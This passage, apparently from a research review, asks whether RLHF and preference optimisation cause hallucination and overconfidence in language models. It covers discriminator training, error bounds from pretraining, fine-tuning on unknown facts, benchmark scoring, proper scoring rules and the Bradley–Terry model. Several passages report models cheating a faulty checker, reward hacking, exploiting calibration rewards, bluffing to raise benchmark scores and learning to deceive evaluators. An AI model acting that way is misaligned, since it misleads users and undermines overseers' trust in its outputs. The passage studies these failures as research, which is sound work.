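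The same arithmetic applies to sentences. Suppose experts say "I am not sure" in 10% of their answers to a certain kind of question. If a model produces that sentence in 50% of its answers, the ideal discriminator gives it a score of 1/6. If the model produces it in only 2%, the score is 5/6, which rewards the model for producing it more often. Training therefore pushes the model towards the experts' rate of 10%.

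The experts' rate of doubt may still be wrong for the model, because experts know things that it doesn't. If they could answer 90% of the questions and the model only half, the model would have to guess on 40% of them to match the experts' rate. A judge who compares answers with what an expert would write can thus encourage hallucination even without disliking hedges. A rater who values "I am not sure" whenever the model doesn't know could teach it to say so in half its answers.

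Reward models can also learn to favour confidence when the raters did not. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* explains that if the base model's confident answers are more often correct, a reward model can learn that sounding confident is good, and training will then reinforce that tone. A confident tone is easier to detect than correctness. Even a reward model trained on accurate ratings could therefore penalise hedging, much as a discriminator penalises grey in an image.

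### Leaving things out and making things up

GAN collapse and hallucination are in one sense opposite failures. A collapsed generator leaves out much of the real data, while a hallucinating model adds things that are not in it. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) defines the two this way. In its setting, a model is given examples from an unknown set of valid statements and must produce new ones. The model hallucinates if it produces a statement outside the set, and it suffers from mode collapse, a term taken from the GAN literature, if it cannot produce everything in the set. For example, a model that can output only the valid statement "I am a language model" has completely collapsed but does not hallucinate.

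They proved that for most collections of possible sets, a large class of models, including those that predict the next token, cannot cover every valid statement without also producing some invalid ones, even with unlimited training examples. A model that gives up breadth can avoid hallucination, so on this account narrowing should help.

Feedback may help even more. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that, for any countable collection, a model can achieve both breadth and validity if it also learns from examples of invalid statements. They suggest that post-training could supply these examples. The proof assumes correct labels, but raters who miss errors would label some invalid statements as valid.

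Narrowing can make a model both more accurate and more overconfident. Suppose each question has two possible dates as answers, and a calibrated model gives one a probability of 60% and the other 40%. If the model samples its answers from these probabilities, it is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If training makes it always give the more likely date, it is right 60% of the time. But the token probability of that date is now close to 100%, so the model is overconfident by about 40 percentage points.

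Narrowing increases hallucination when it removes hedges and abstentions, as in the earlier worked model. Because the effect depends on which answers are lost, a measured loss of variety does not by itself show that a language model has become less truthful.

### Language models with real discriminators

Several groups have trained language models against a discriminator that keeps learning. Zhang and colleagues replaced the reward model in RLHF with such a discriminator, which they trained in alternation with the language model to distinguish experts' answers from the model's. This required no human rankings. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, on a dataset of questions about short texts. The model learned that answers should be short, but it did not learn to pick the correct words from the text. In a later experiment with larger models, of 1.4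 billion parameters, they did not test for hallucination.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, separated form from correctness more cleanly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to fix faulty programs, using a discriminator that compared its fixes with human ones. With the discriminator alone, the model learned to make small, human-looking edits, but its accuracy did not improve. They then added a program that tested each fix, and set the discriminator's score to 0 for any fix that failed. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed small.

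The discriminator also prevented some of the failures that the comparison with GANs might lead us to expect. The model trained with it wrote more varied stories than a model trained only on a judge's verdicts, because a discriminator can penalise any feature that appears suspiciously often. In a number puzzle with a deliberately faulty checker, training on the checker alone taught the model to cheat. When the discriminator was added, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60% and the model cheated very little.

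These experiments support the comparison's claim that a model trained against a judge of appearance learns to produce output that looks right, but they count against the claim that training against an adversary narrows a model's output. A discriminator that keeps adapting can preserve variety, though it makes training harder. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) found that the discriminator's changing reward destabilised learning, and started with only one discriminator update for every five updates of the music model. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the opposite danger, that a discriminator that learns too slowly gives a noisy reward the policy can exploit.

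A discriminator can also replace the KL penalty. In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained discriminators to distinguish the policy's internal representations from the reference model's, and penalised the policy when the discriminators succeeded. The preference data still determined which answers the policy should favour, and the discriminators only limited how far the policy moved from the reference model.

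Other work uses adversarial training to make the reward model harder to exploit. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) treat the policy in RLHF as an adversary of the reward model. They report that reward models trained to resist manipulated text led to less reward hacking and better-aligned language models.

The adversary can also look for errors instead of signs of artificiality. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator corrupts correct reasoning steps and the reward model learns to detect the corruption. *RLAC* (2025) has a language model write a four-sentence biography and instructs a critic to find the sentence with the most clearly verifiable factual error. The critic relies on its existing knowledge, so, like a human rater, it can catch a false birthday only if it has learned the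 real one.

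## The case that hallucination comes from elsewhere in training

A language model can invent a birthday before it undergoes any preference optimisation. Three proposed causes of hallucination don't involve preferences: text prediction in pretraining, imitation of example answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and benchmarks that mark answers as right or wrong. If these explain most confident errors, critics of preference optimisation are blaming the wrong part of training.

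### Errors from predicting text

Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated base model will make errors even if its training text contains none. The proof links generating statements to an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. In an imaginary test, half of the statements come from the training distribution, so they are all valid, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Then

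error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misjudgement rate is the share of the test it gets wrong. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to false ones, so it is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text those statements make up.

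The bound follows from the two ways the model can misjudge a statement. If it accepts a tenth of all the errors, it gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of its output. If it rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of real text, and it is calibrated, a tenth of its output must also be statements it would reject. Valid statements in that tenth can make up at most |V|/|E| of the total output, and the rest of the tenth is errors. The bound includes a factor of 2 because each kind of statement is only half of the test.

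Suppose a model has learned only that a person's birthday is one of 365 dates, and gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so when the model is used as a judge, it rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. With δ at zero, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text poorly. If people give a date in 90% of their replies to questions about dates, this model's δ is 0.9. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining favours a small δ. If δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down together would reduce the training loss, so a model that has nearly minimised its loss should have a small δ.

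The result does not depend on next-word prediction or on any particular kind of network. It assumes error-free training text, which makes the bound conservative, since real text contains falsehoods that a model can copy. It also assumes that pretraining leaves the model roughly calibrated, in the limited sense that δ measures.

### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues tie the error rate to the singleton rate, which one could in principle calculate from the training text. For birthdays, it is the share of statements that concern someone who appears only once. If the text had ten such statements, with five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about two obscure people, the singleton rate would be two in ten, or 20%.

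The idea comes from Alan Turing, who estimated the chance that the next item in a sample will be new by the share of items seen exactly once so far. With a singleton rate of 20%, about a fifth of further birthday questions of the same kind should concern people the model has never read about. A calibrated base model will still supply dates for them, and almost all will be wrong. This leads to the paper's rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. The model may have memorised the birthdays of the people who appear once, so they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong, but their number indicates how many others are missing.

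The formal version assumes that answers are random and independent, that each can be written in only one way, and that the questions come from the same distribution as the training data. It also subtracts δ and some corrections that shrink as the data grows. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate before subtracting δ is about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with a hundred million. The paper also describes a calibrated method whose error rate barely exceeds the singleton rate, so the bound is nearly tight for large datasets.

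*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which models were trained on biographies of invented people and then tested on people who were not in the training data. Without any preference training, the models gave wrong details about the new people with considerable confidence, although they were less confident than about people they had seen.

The theorem is about false statements and does not predict overconfidence. The model with 365 equally likely dates has the right amount of uncertainty in its token probabilities, even though it states each date it samples without hedging.

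### Imitating answers the model does not know

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, partly blamed supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for hallucination in a 2023 talk reported by the technology news site The Decoder. He compared a pretrained model's knowledge to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers off the graph. If a training example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and that fact is in the graph, the model learns to report it. If another example asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and *Solo* is not in the graph, the model learns to make up an answer, even though the answer in the example is correct.

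Goldberg (2023) set out the argument at greater length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. The people who write example answers cannot see what the model knows, so they cannot avoid teaching it answers it does not know. Memorising such an answer does little harm, but a model that generalises from it, as its developers want, learns to make up answers. Training on a stronger model's answers has the same drawback, and Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would hallucinate more. Goldberg added that they may also learn to say "I don't know" to questions that they can answer but ChatGPT could not.

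Both men saw reinforcement learning as part of the solution, provided that the reward for abstaining falls between those for a right answer and a wrong one. When a model writes its own answers, its fabrications get low scores, so in the long run it should learn to rely on the knowledge it has. DeVilling argues nearly the reverse, that RLHF teaches a model to fabricate. Reinforcement learning discourages fabrication only if the scorer notices it, and Schulman had doubts about that. He described RLHF as relying on "what's convincing, what sounds right", and noted that the people who label answers may lack the information to check them. A ranking also doesn't show how much better one answer is than another, which makes it hard to teach a model exactly when to express doubt.

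A reader of Goldberg's essay objected that OpenAI's InstructGPT results were evidence against it, since the fine-tuned models hallucinated less than either the base models or those trained with RLHF. Another reader replied that the advantage over RLHF was small and held only for the largest model. The objection is also weaker than it looks because InstructGPT's hallucination count covered only tasks with a supplied text, while Goldberg's argument is explicitly about questions the model has to answer from memory.

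### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of examples, sampled many answers, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right one. Then they fine-tuned the model on question-and-answer sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

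The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. With fifty passes it learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions fell. The relation was close to linear. Accuracy dropped by about 0.8 percentage points for every 10% of the training set that consisted of unknown facts the model had learned. The accuracy of a model trained only on unknown facts fell from 96% to 56% on questions that the base model had answered reliably.

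Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, the model trained on the original answers replied to every test question and got 43% right at the best stopping point. The model trained on the new labels replied to 59% of the questions and got 62% of those right. Wrong answers therefore fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, while right answers fell by about 7 points. With the new labels, extended training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered.

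Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, hypothesised that a model facing a question beyond its knowledge makes a blind guess, giving whatever response would have done best on average across the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions in which the correct option for unfamiliar questions was always B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's answers moved towards an even split between B and C. When they labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that answer on unfamiliar test questions. When they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to questions chosen without regard to familiarity, the model abstained as often on questions it could answer as on those it couldn't.

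The same pattern appeared in reinforcement learning experiments. A right answer received a reward of 2 and a wrong one −3, while abstaining received −3 in one version and 0 in the other. Guessing at random among four options yields 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than abstaining in the first version but worse in the second. On unfamiliar questions, models trained on the first version guessed and models trained on the second abstained.

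A reward model can also learn this habit. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to recognise correct answers. When the unfamiliar answers in the training data were all correct, the reward model learned to score unfamiliar answers as correct. It would then reward a policy for inventing facts. The fault Schulman found in imitation can therefore return in preference optimisation through the reward model.

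In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) question whether the drop in accuracy that Gekhman and colleagues measured earlier is a learned habit. They reproduced the drop in three open models. Accuracy on known facts that were not in the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the models learned the new facts. Without new facts in the training data, it stayed at about 96%. The researchers then taught a model the countries of up to a million invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If learning unknown answers simply teaches a model to make things up, both kinds of name should reduce accuracy by similar amounts.

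When the model was trained on a million new places, its accuracy on real places fell by up to 39 points if the new places had realistic names, but by at most 4 if they had identifiers. With ten thousand new places, the drop grew at each step from 2.1 points to 10.3 as the names became more like real ones. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference. A model stores similar names in similar ways, so an update that places the invented Bergadena in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece.

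This result covers only errors about facts the model had learned before fine-tuning, which are what Kaplan and colleagues count as hallucinations. Schulman was mainly concerned with questions whose answers the model had never learned, and Kang and colleagues' experiments support him on those. SFT thus seems to cause hallucination in two ways, by damaging stored facts and by shaping how a model responds when it has no stored fact to report.

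Kaplan and colleagues reduced this damage by adding a penalty for moving away from an earlier version's output probabilities, which they liken to the KL penalty in RLHF. The loss of known facts fell from about 15 points to 2. With 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a real instruction dataset, the penalty cut that loss from 7.4 points to 1.7. RLHF's penalty may protect stored facts similarly, but they did not test this.

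### Marking that rewards a guess

The remaining account is that benchmark scoring gives models an incentive to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so a model maximises its expected score by never abstaining. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a student bluffing in an exam. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from one to ten, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

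Two hypothetical models can each answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing. One abstains on the remaining 40, and the other guesses and gets a quarter of them right.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60 |
| Guessing | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | −20 |

On a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, the guessing model wins by ten points. The last column uses the remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose. They would choose a confidence threshold t, deduct t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer and leave "I don't know" at zero. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

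p − (1−p)·t/(1−t)

The expected score from answering is above zero when p(1−t) > (1−p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The penalty is 1 when t is 0.5, 3 when t is 0.75, and 9 when t is 0.9. (The paper mistakenly prints 2 for t = 0.75, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.) Setting t to zero gives ordinary marking, under which any guess is worth making.

Penalising wrong answers in exams is an old idea, and researchers had already used such penalties in tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state the confidence threshold for answering, because otherwise a cautious model and a bold one can each be best under some unstated penalty. With stated thresholds, one model can be best at all of them by answering whenever its confidence is above the threshold. They call this behavioural calibration, and researchers can test it without asking the model for a percentage.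 Kalai and colleagues also want the main benchmarks, such as SWE-bench for programming, to include the penalties, because a good result on a separate hallucination test matters little if every other leaderboard rewards guessing.

Missed errors lower the real threshold for answering, as they did with the raters in the earlier worked model. With t at 0.75, if a marker accepts half of all errors as correct, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever p is above 0.5. If the marker catches only a quarter of errors, guessing is always better than abstaining. This matters little for multiple-choice tests with an answer key, more when a language model does the marking, and most for human raters with no key.

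Kalai and colleagues say in their plain-language summary that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Benchmarks influence models indirectly, because developers choose data, rewards and finished models partly by benchmark scores. How strong that influence is remains an empirical question, which the proof about guessing cannot settle. In RLVR, scoring can affect training directly, because the program's score is the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a moderate reward for "I don't know" to RLVR significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

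### Errors that are not guesses

According to the grading argument, a hallucination is a guess by a model that could have known it was guessing. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai fit this description, but not all errors do. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a model can also give a wrong answer by repeating a common human misconception rather than guessing at random. Such errors tend to be consistent, so methods that look for disagreement among repeated answers can miss them.

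A confidence threshold does not stop these errors either. If a model assigns 90% probability to a myth, its expected score for stating the myth is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, even with a penalty of 3 for being wrong. A better-designed penalty would not help until the model's confidence was better founded.

Kalai and colleagues' account of pretraining is broader than their account of grading and can include such cases. Training text contains myths, and a base model learns them. A model may also be unable to represent a pattern in the text. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and found the one D. An older kind of model, which predicts each word from only the previous two, cannot use an earlier pronoun to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "out of", so it is wrong at least half the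 time when both are equally common.

Preference training may remove some of the myths, because raters often recognise them. Ordinary raters are most likely to miss errors about the obscure facts that the singleton argument covers.

### What is left for preference training to do

All three accounts show that hallucination can arise without preference optimisation, but they don't rule out that preference optimisation adds to it. The lower bound applies only to models that are still calibrated predictors of text, and Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that answered questions from a fixed database, used a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Later training can move a model towards that behaviour or away from it.

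Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 out of 100 questions about birthdays. In its training text, people who cannot answer a question admit it half the time, so the base model invents ten dates and says "I don't know" ten times. If preference training rewards any answer over an admission of ignorance, the model invents 20 dates. If it rewards the admission, the model invents none. The model knows the same 80 birthdays in every case, because pretraining determined how many questions it could answer. The later stages only change whether it invents an answer or admits ignorance on the other 20.

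The grading account is itself a claim about those later stages. According to FAR.AI, a research organisation that hosted a talk on the work by Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, post-training makes hallucination worse by penalising "I don't know" as much as an error. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the overlap with preference training explicit by listing reward models alongside benchmarks and leaderboards as sources of the incentive to guess. It argues that rewarding detail and confidence over accuracy will shift a policy towards detailed fabrication.

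Right-or-wrong marking is a special case of the earlier model of a rater. If the rater catches every error but scores an abstention at −1, the same as an error, any guess with a chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Undetected errors and harsh scoring of "I don't know" are therefore separate causes of guessing, and either is enough.

This weakens the case for judges who can detect errors, the remedy suggested by the human-judge reading of "inherently". A benchmark with a perfect answer key catches every error, yet a model that bluffs still scores higher on it than one that admits uncertainty. A better judge has to score an honest "I don't know" above a wrong answer, and developers can set that rule for ordinary raters or in a program.

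## The case that a well-designed reward teaches honesty

If scoring determines whether a model bluffs or admits ignorance, better scoring should make it more honest. On this view, reinforcement learning can fix hallucination, and the problem with RLHF is what developers have rewarded. The argument depends on a mathematical result about rewards for stated probabilities. That result also implies that pairwise comparisons have a weakness that would remain even if judges knew every answer.

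### Learning when to doubt

In his 2023 talk, Schulman suggested that language models could often distinguish simple questions they could answer correctly from those they could not. Fine-tuning examples can teach a model to express doubt, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake. But according to The Decoder, he said that imitating such examples does not teach a model when to do these things, and that reinforcement learning can.

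Suppose a model is trained on the example answer "I'm not sure, but I think the capital of Liechtenstein is Vaduz". If it already knows the capital, it learns to express doubt about something it knows. If the model instead writes its own answers and a marker scores them, its flat statements score well when it knows the answer and badly when it is guessing. It can then learn to hedge when it is unsure.

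Imitation can also teach a model to say "I don't know" if developers first find out what the model knows. In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues and by Kang and colleagues, models learned to abstain when trained on "I don't know" labels matched to gaps in their own knowledge. Reinforcement learning doesn't need this separate test, but it needs some imitation to get started. Goldberg pointed out that a model that never says "I don't know" can never earn a reward for it, so fine-tuning may have to introduce the phrase. He also warned that either method could teach a model to say it too often.

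### Putting numbers on the outcomes

Goldberg suggested a very high score for a right answer, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer, and added that this is "not easy to get right". Hedged answers can be fitted into the same order. The two sets of rewards below both rank the outcomes from confident and right down to confident and wrong:

| Outcome | Rewards A | Rewards B |
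|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged and right | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Confident and wrong | −3 | −0.6 |

If the model's best guess is right with probability p, a hedged answer earns p − 0.5 on average under both sets of rewards. A confident answer earns 4p − 3 under A and 1.6p − 0.6 under B. Under A, the model should abstain when p is below 0.5, hedge when p is between 0.5 and about 0.83, and answer confidently above that. Under B, it should answer confidently whenever p is above 0.375, and hedging is never the best choice. Putting the rewards in the right order is therefore not enough to teach a model to hedge, because their sizes matter too.

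### Rewarding an honest probability

A model can also state a probability q that its answer is right. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let the reward be

−(q − y)²

This is the Brier score with its sign reversed. *RL-ARC* (2026), a paper on calibrating reasoning models, traces the score to work by Brier in 1950. If the model believes that its answer is right with probability p, its expected reward is

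−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, and −(q − p)² reaches its maximum of zero when q equals p. The model therefore does best by stating the probability it believes. If p = 0.7, the average reward is −0.21 for stating 0.7, −0.25 for stating 0.5 and −0.30 for stating 1. A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Squaring the error is essential here. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being correct. If the penalty were simply the distance between q and y, the average penalty would be 0.42 for stating 0.7 and only 0.30 for stating 1. A model trained on that penalty would state 1 for anything to which it assigned a probability above 0.5.

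Another proper scoring rule gives log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. Pretraining uses a logarithmic score of this kind for each next token, which helps explain why base models' token probabilities are often well calibrated. Schulman made this connection in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*.

The Brier reward has a loophole when a model chooses its own answers. A model can give an obviously false answer, state a confidence of 0 and earn the maximum reward of 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, closes the loophole by adding a point for a right answer:

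y − (q − y)²

A model that states its true confidence now earns p² on average, so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The paper proves that a reward of this type encourages both accuracy and calibration if its scoring rule is bounded. The logarithmic rule is unbounded, and under it an honest guess at p = 0.5 earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberate error with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploit some rewards that combine correctness and confidence.

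The combined reward is closely related to the threshold penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks. Suppose a marker picks a threshold t uniformly at random between 0 and 1 for each question, and gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If a model answers whenever its confidence q is above t, its score averaged over t is exactly half the combined reward.

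Ordinary RLVR gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model has no direct incentive to state an honest probability. This reward also pushes token probabilities to extremes, because a model is right most often when it always gives the more likely answer, as in the earlier example of two possible dates. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) therefore predicts that a model trained this way will be overconfident.

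That paper also describes an open-source project that changes the reward by subtracting the probability with which the model chose its answer. Suppose one answer is 70% likely to be right and the only alternative is 30% likely. If the model chooses the first answer with token probability π, that answer earns 0.7 − π on average, and the second earns 0.3 − (1 − π). Both averages are zero when π is 0.7. Training favours the second answer when π is above 0.7 and the first when π is below it, so π settles at 0.7, the true probability that the first answer is right.

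Reinforcement learning with these rewards can, in principle, produce calibrated confidence. But the rewards score each answer against the truth rather than comparing answers, so they do not show that preference optimisation can do the same.

### What a comparison leaves out

As Schulman noted, a ranking does not show how much better one answer is than another. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry model has no systematic way to use that information even when judges supply it.

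The fitted score difference depends on how many judges agree, so a slight preference that almost everyone shares can produce a large difference. If 99 of 100 judges prefer an answer without a typing error, the best-fitting difference is log(99/1), or about 4.6. If 60 of 100 judges prefer an answer with a safe drug dose to one with a dangerous dose, the difference is about 0.41. If the judges are unanimous, the best-fitting difference is infinite, and the learned difference stays finite only because training is limited.

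Whitfill (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved that no algorithm that relies only on comparisons of which response people prefer can systematically find the model they would like best. One model might fix a factual error on one prompt, and another might improve the style on a different prompt. Comparisons can show that people like both changes, but not which change matters more to them.

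The missing information is especially important for confidence. Suppose a model's answer is right with probability 0.7, and a judge who knows the truth compares two versions of it, one with a stated confidence of 70% and one with 100%. The judge always chooses the version with the higher Brier reward:

| Outcome | Reward for stating 70% | Reward for stating 100% | Judge's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
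| Right (70% of cases) | −0.09 | 0 | 100% |
| Wrong (30% of cases) | −0.49 | −1 | 70% |
| Average | −0.21 | −0.30 | |

The honest version has the higher average reward but loses 70% of the comparisons, because the overconfident version usually wins by a little and occasionally loses by a lot. The verdicts record only which version won, so a reward model that could not tell right answers from wrong ones would score the overconfident version higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Even if the reward model could tell them apart, the policy would still gain on average from claiming certainty if the model learned equally large differences for the two cases, because the policy's answer is right more often than wrong.

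In this example, preference optimisation teaches overconfidence even though the judge catches every error and doesn't dislike doubt. This gives some support to the any-signal reading of "inherently", which the comparison with GANs did not. But the result depends on the judge comparing single answers. A judge who looked at the model's record on a hundred similar questions would prefer 70%.

Less consistent judges could also avoid the problem. Suppose they chose the 100% version in 52% of comparisons when the answer was right, and the 70% version in 62% when it was wrong. The fitted differences would then be close to the true differences in Brier reward, 0.09 and 0.51, and training would favour the honest version. The Bradley–Terry model can therefore recover the strength of a preference if judges disagree more when the difference in reward is smaller. But on questions of fact, well-informed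 judges may agree almost every time, however small the difference is.

Developers can also ask people directly how strongly they prefer a response. Whitfill collected 25,000 judgements based on how much people would pay for a better response, and reports that adding this data improved results on Arena-Hard. That benchmark tests general answer quality, so the improvement isn't evidence that the models became more honest. People also won't pay extra to avoid an error they haven't noticed. *Beyond Binary Preferences* instead uses ordered levels of preference and learns how large a score difference corresponds to each level. Its reward models predict the level to within one step about 85% of the time.

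### A concession and a guess

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, has accepted part of this criticism. In 2023 OpenAI published a plot showing that GPT-4's token probabilities were less well calibrated after post-training than before. In an online discussion of the plot, one participant found it curious that RLHF did not seem to amount to a proper scoring rule on factual questions, and thought models would probably be better if it did. Christiano agreed that it probably did not, even when a user asks the model for a probability, because learned reward functions make poor quantitative trade-offs. But he did not think this explained the plot, because a model that always gives its most likely answer will appear miscalibrated on such a test.

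RLHF might still work well enough in practice with better feedback. Jacob Hilton, who led OpenAI's WebGPT project on answering questions with web sources, guessed in 2022 that about 100 times more RLHF would be plenty for models of the time to express calibrated uncertainty well. He called this wild speculation and said it would depend on careful attention to the rewards, possibly including changes to the usual training method.

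WebGPT used about 20,000 comparisons, so a hundredfold increase would mean about two million, which is still small beside the roughly 300 billion tokens used to pretrain GPT-3. Hilton thought that much of the cost of RLHF lay in staff time and computing, so 100 times more data need not cost 100 times as much. He also expected developers to make progress with less data, partly by automating some of the evaluation.

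Hilton considered the quality of feedback more important than its quantity. Raters' random mistakes tend to cancel out as the data grows, but if raters share a mistake, the model learns to do the wrong thing consistently, such as deceiving its evaluators. Schulman similarly said on the podcast TalkRL that consistent biases worried him more than noise, and that better instructions could correct them. Quantity has since become less of an obstacle. Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs, roughly 50 times as many as WebGPT, but this tests Hilton's guess only if the rewards also met his condition.

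### Where the true answer comes from

The main objection to scoring rules is that they require someone to know whether an answer is true. No fact determines whether a eulogy is moving or a business plan is wise. Long factual answers can also be hard to score. Schulman noted that they are rarely wrong throughout and more often mix true and false statements. In an extreme case, a hundred lines of code might contain a single error. Other long answers mislead without stating anything false.

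Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) point out in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* that once the outcome of a forecast is known, developers can calculate its Brier score without knowing the true probability. They add that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards nevertheless makes calibration worse in practice, so a theoretically sound scoring rule does not guarantee a calibrated model.

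Developers can automate part of the checking for questions that already have answers. Goldberg proposed training a separate model to compare a chatbot's answer with one written by a person and judge whether the two mean the same thing, or whether one contains facts missing from the other. Developers could then score many attempts against a single human answer. Schulman also suggested using AI models to help train other models, because human labellers were struggling to keep up.

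Researchers have found ways to extend scoring rules to longer text. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* describes a method in which the model states its confidence in each sentence. The model receives a logarithmic reward for each sentence, based on that confidence and on whether a judge finds the sentence factually correct.

*Linguistic Calibration of Language Models* (2024) scores a model's text by its effect on readers. A reader uses the text to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question, and a proper scoring rule compares those probabilities with the true answer. The model gets a higher reward when its hedges lead the reader to well-founded probabilities. The method still needs questions with known answers, but the text can take any form.

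Automated checkers miss errors too, and a proper scoring rule does not correct for that. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and catches a share d of wrong ones. The model earns most by stating the probability that the checker will accept its answer, which is

1 − (1 − p)d

If the model's answers are right half the time and the checker catches a fifth of the errors, the checker accepts 90% of the answers, so the reward is highest when the model states 90% confidence. That confidence is calibrated to the checker's verdicts but is 40 percentage points higher than the model's true accuracy. If the checker caught 90% of the errors, the best confidence to state would be 55%, only five points too high.

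## Do raters and reward models punish doubt more than error?

DeVilling claims that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one. In the earlier bridge example, testing this means comparing the hedged version with "The bridge opened in 1934" to see whether raters penalise the hedge more than the error. Comparing the flat and hedged versions measures only the penalty for hedging, because both give 1932. Most of the evidence for a bias against doubt comes from answers with the same content, or from texts whose accuracy nobody checked.

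### Hedges in reward scores and human ratings

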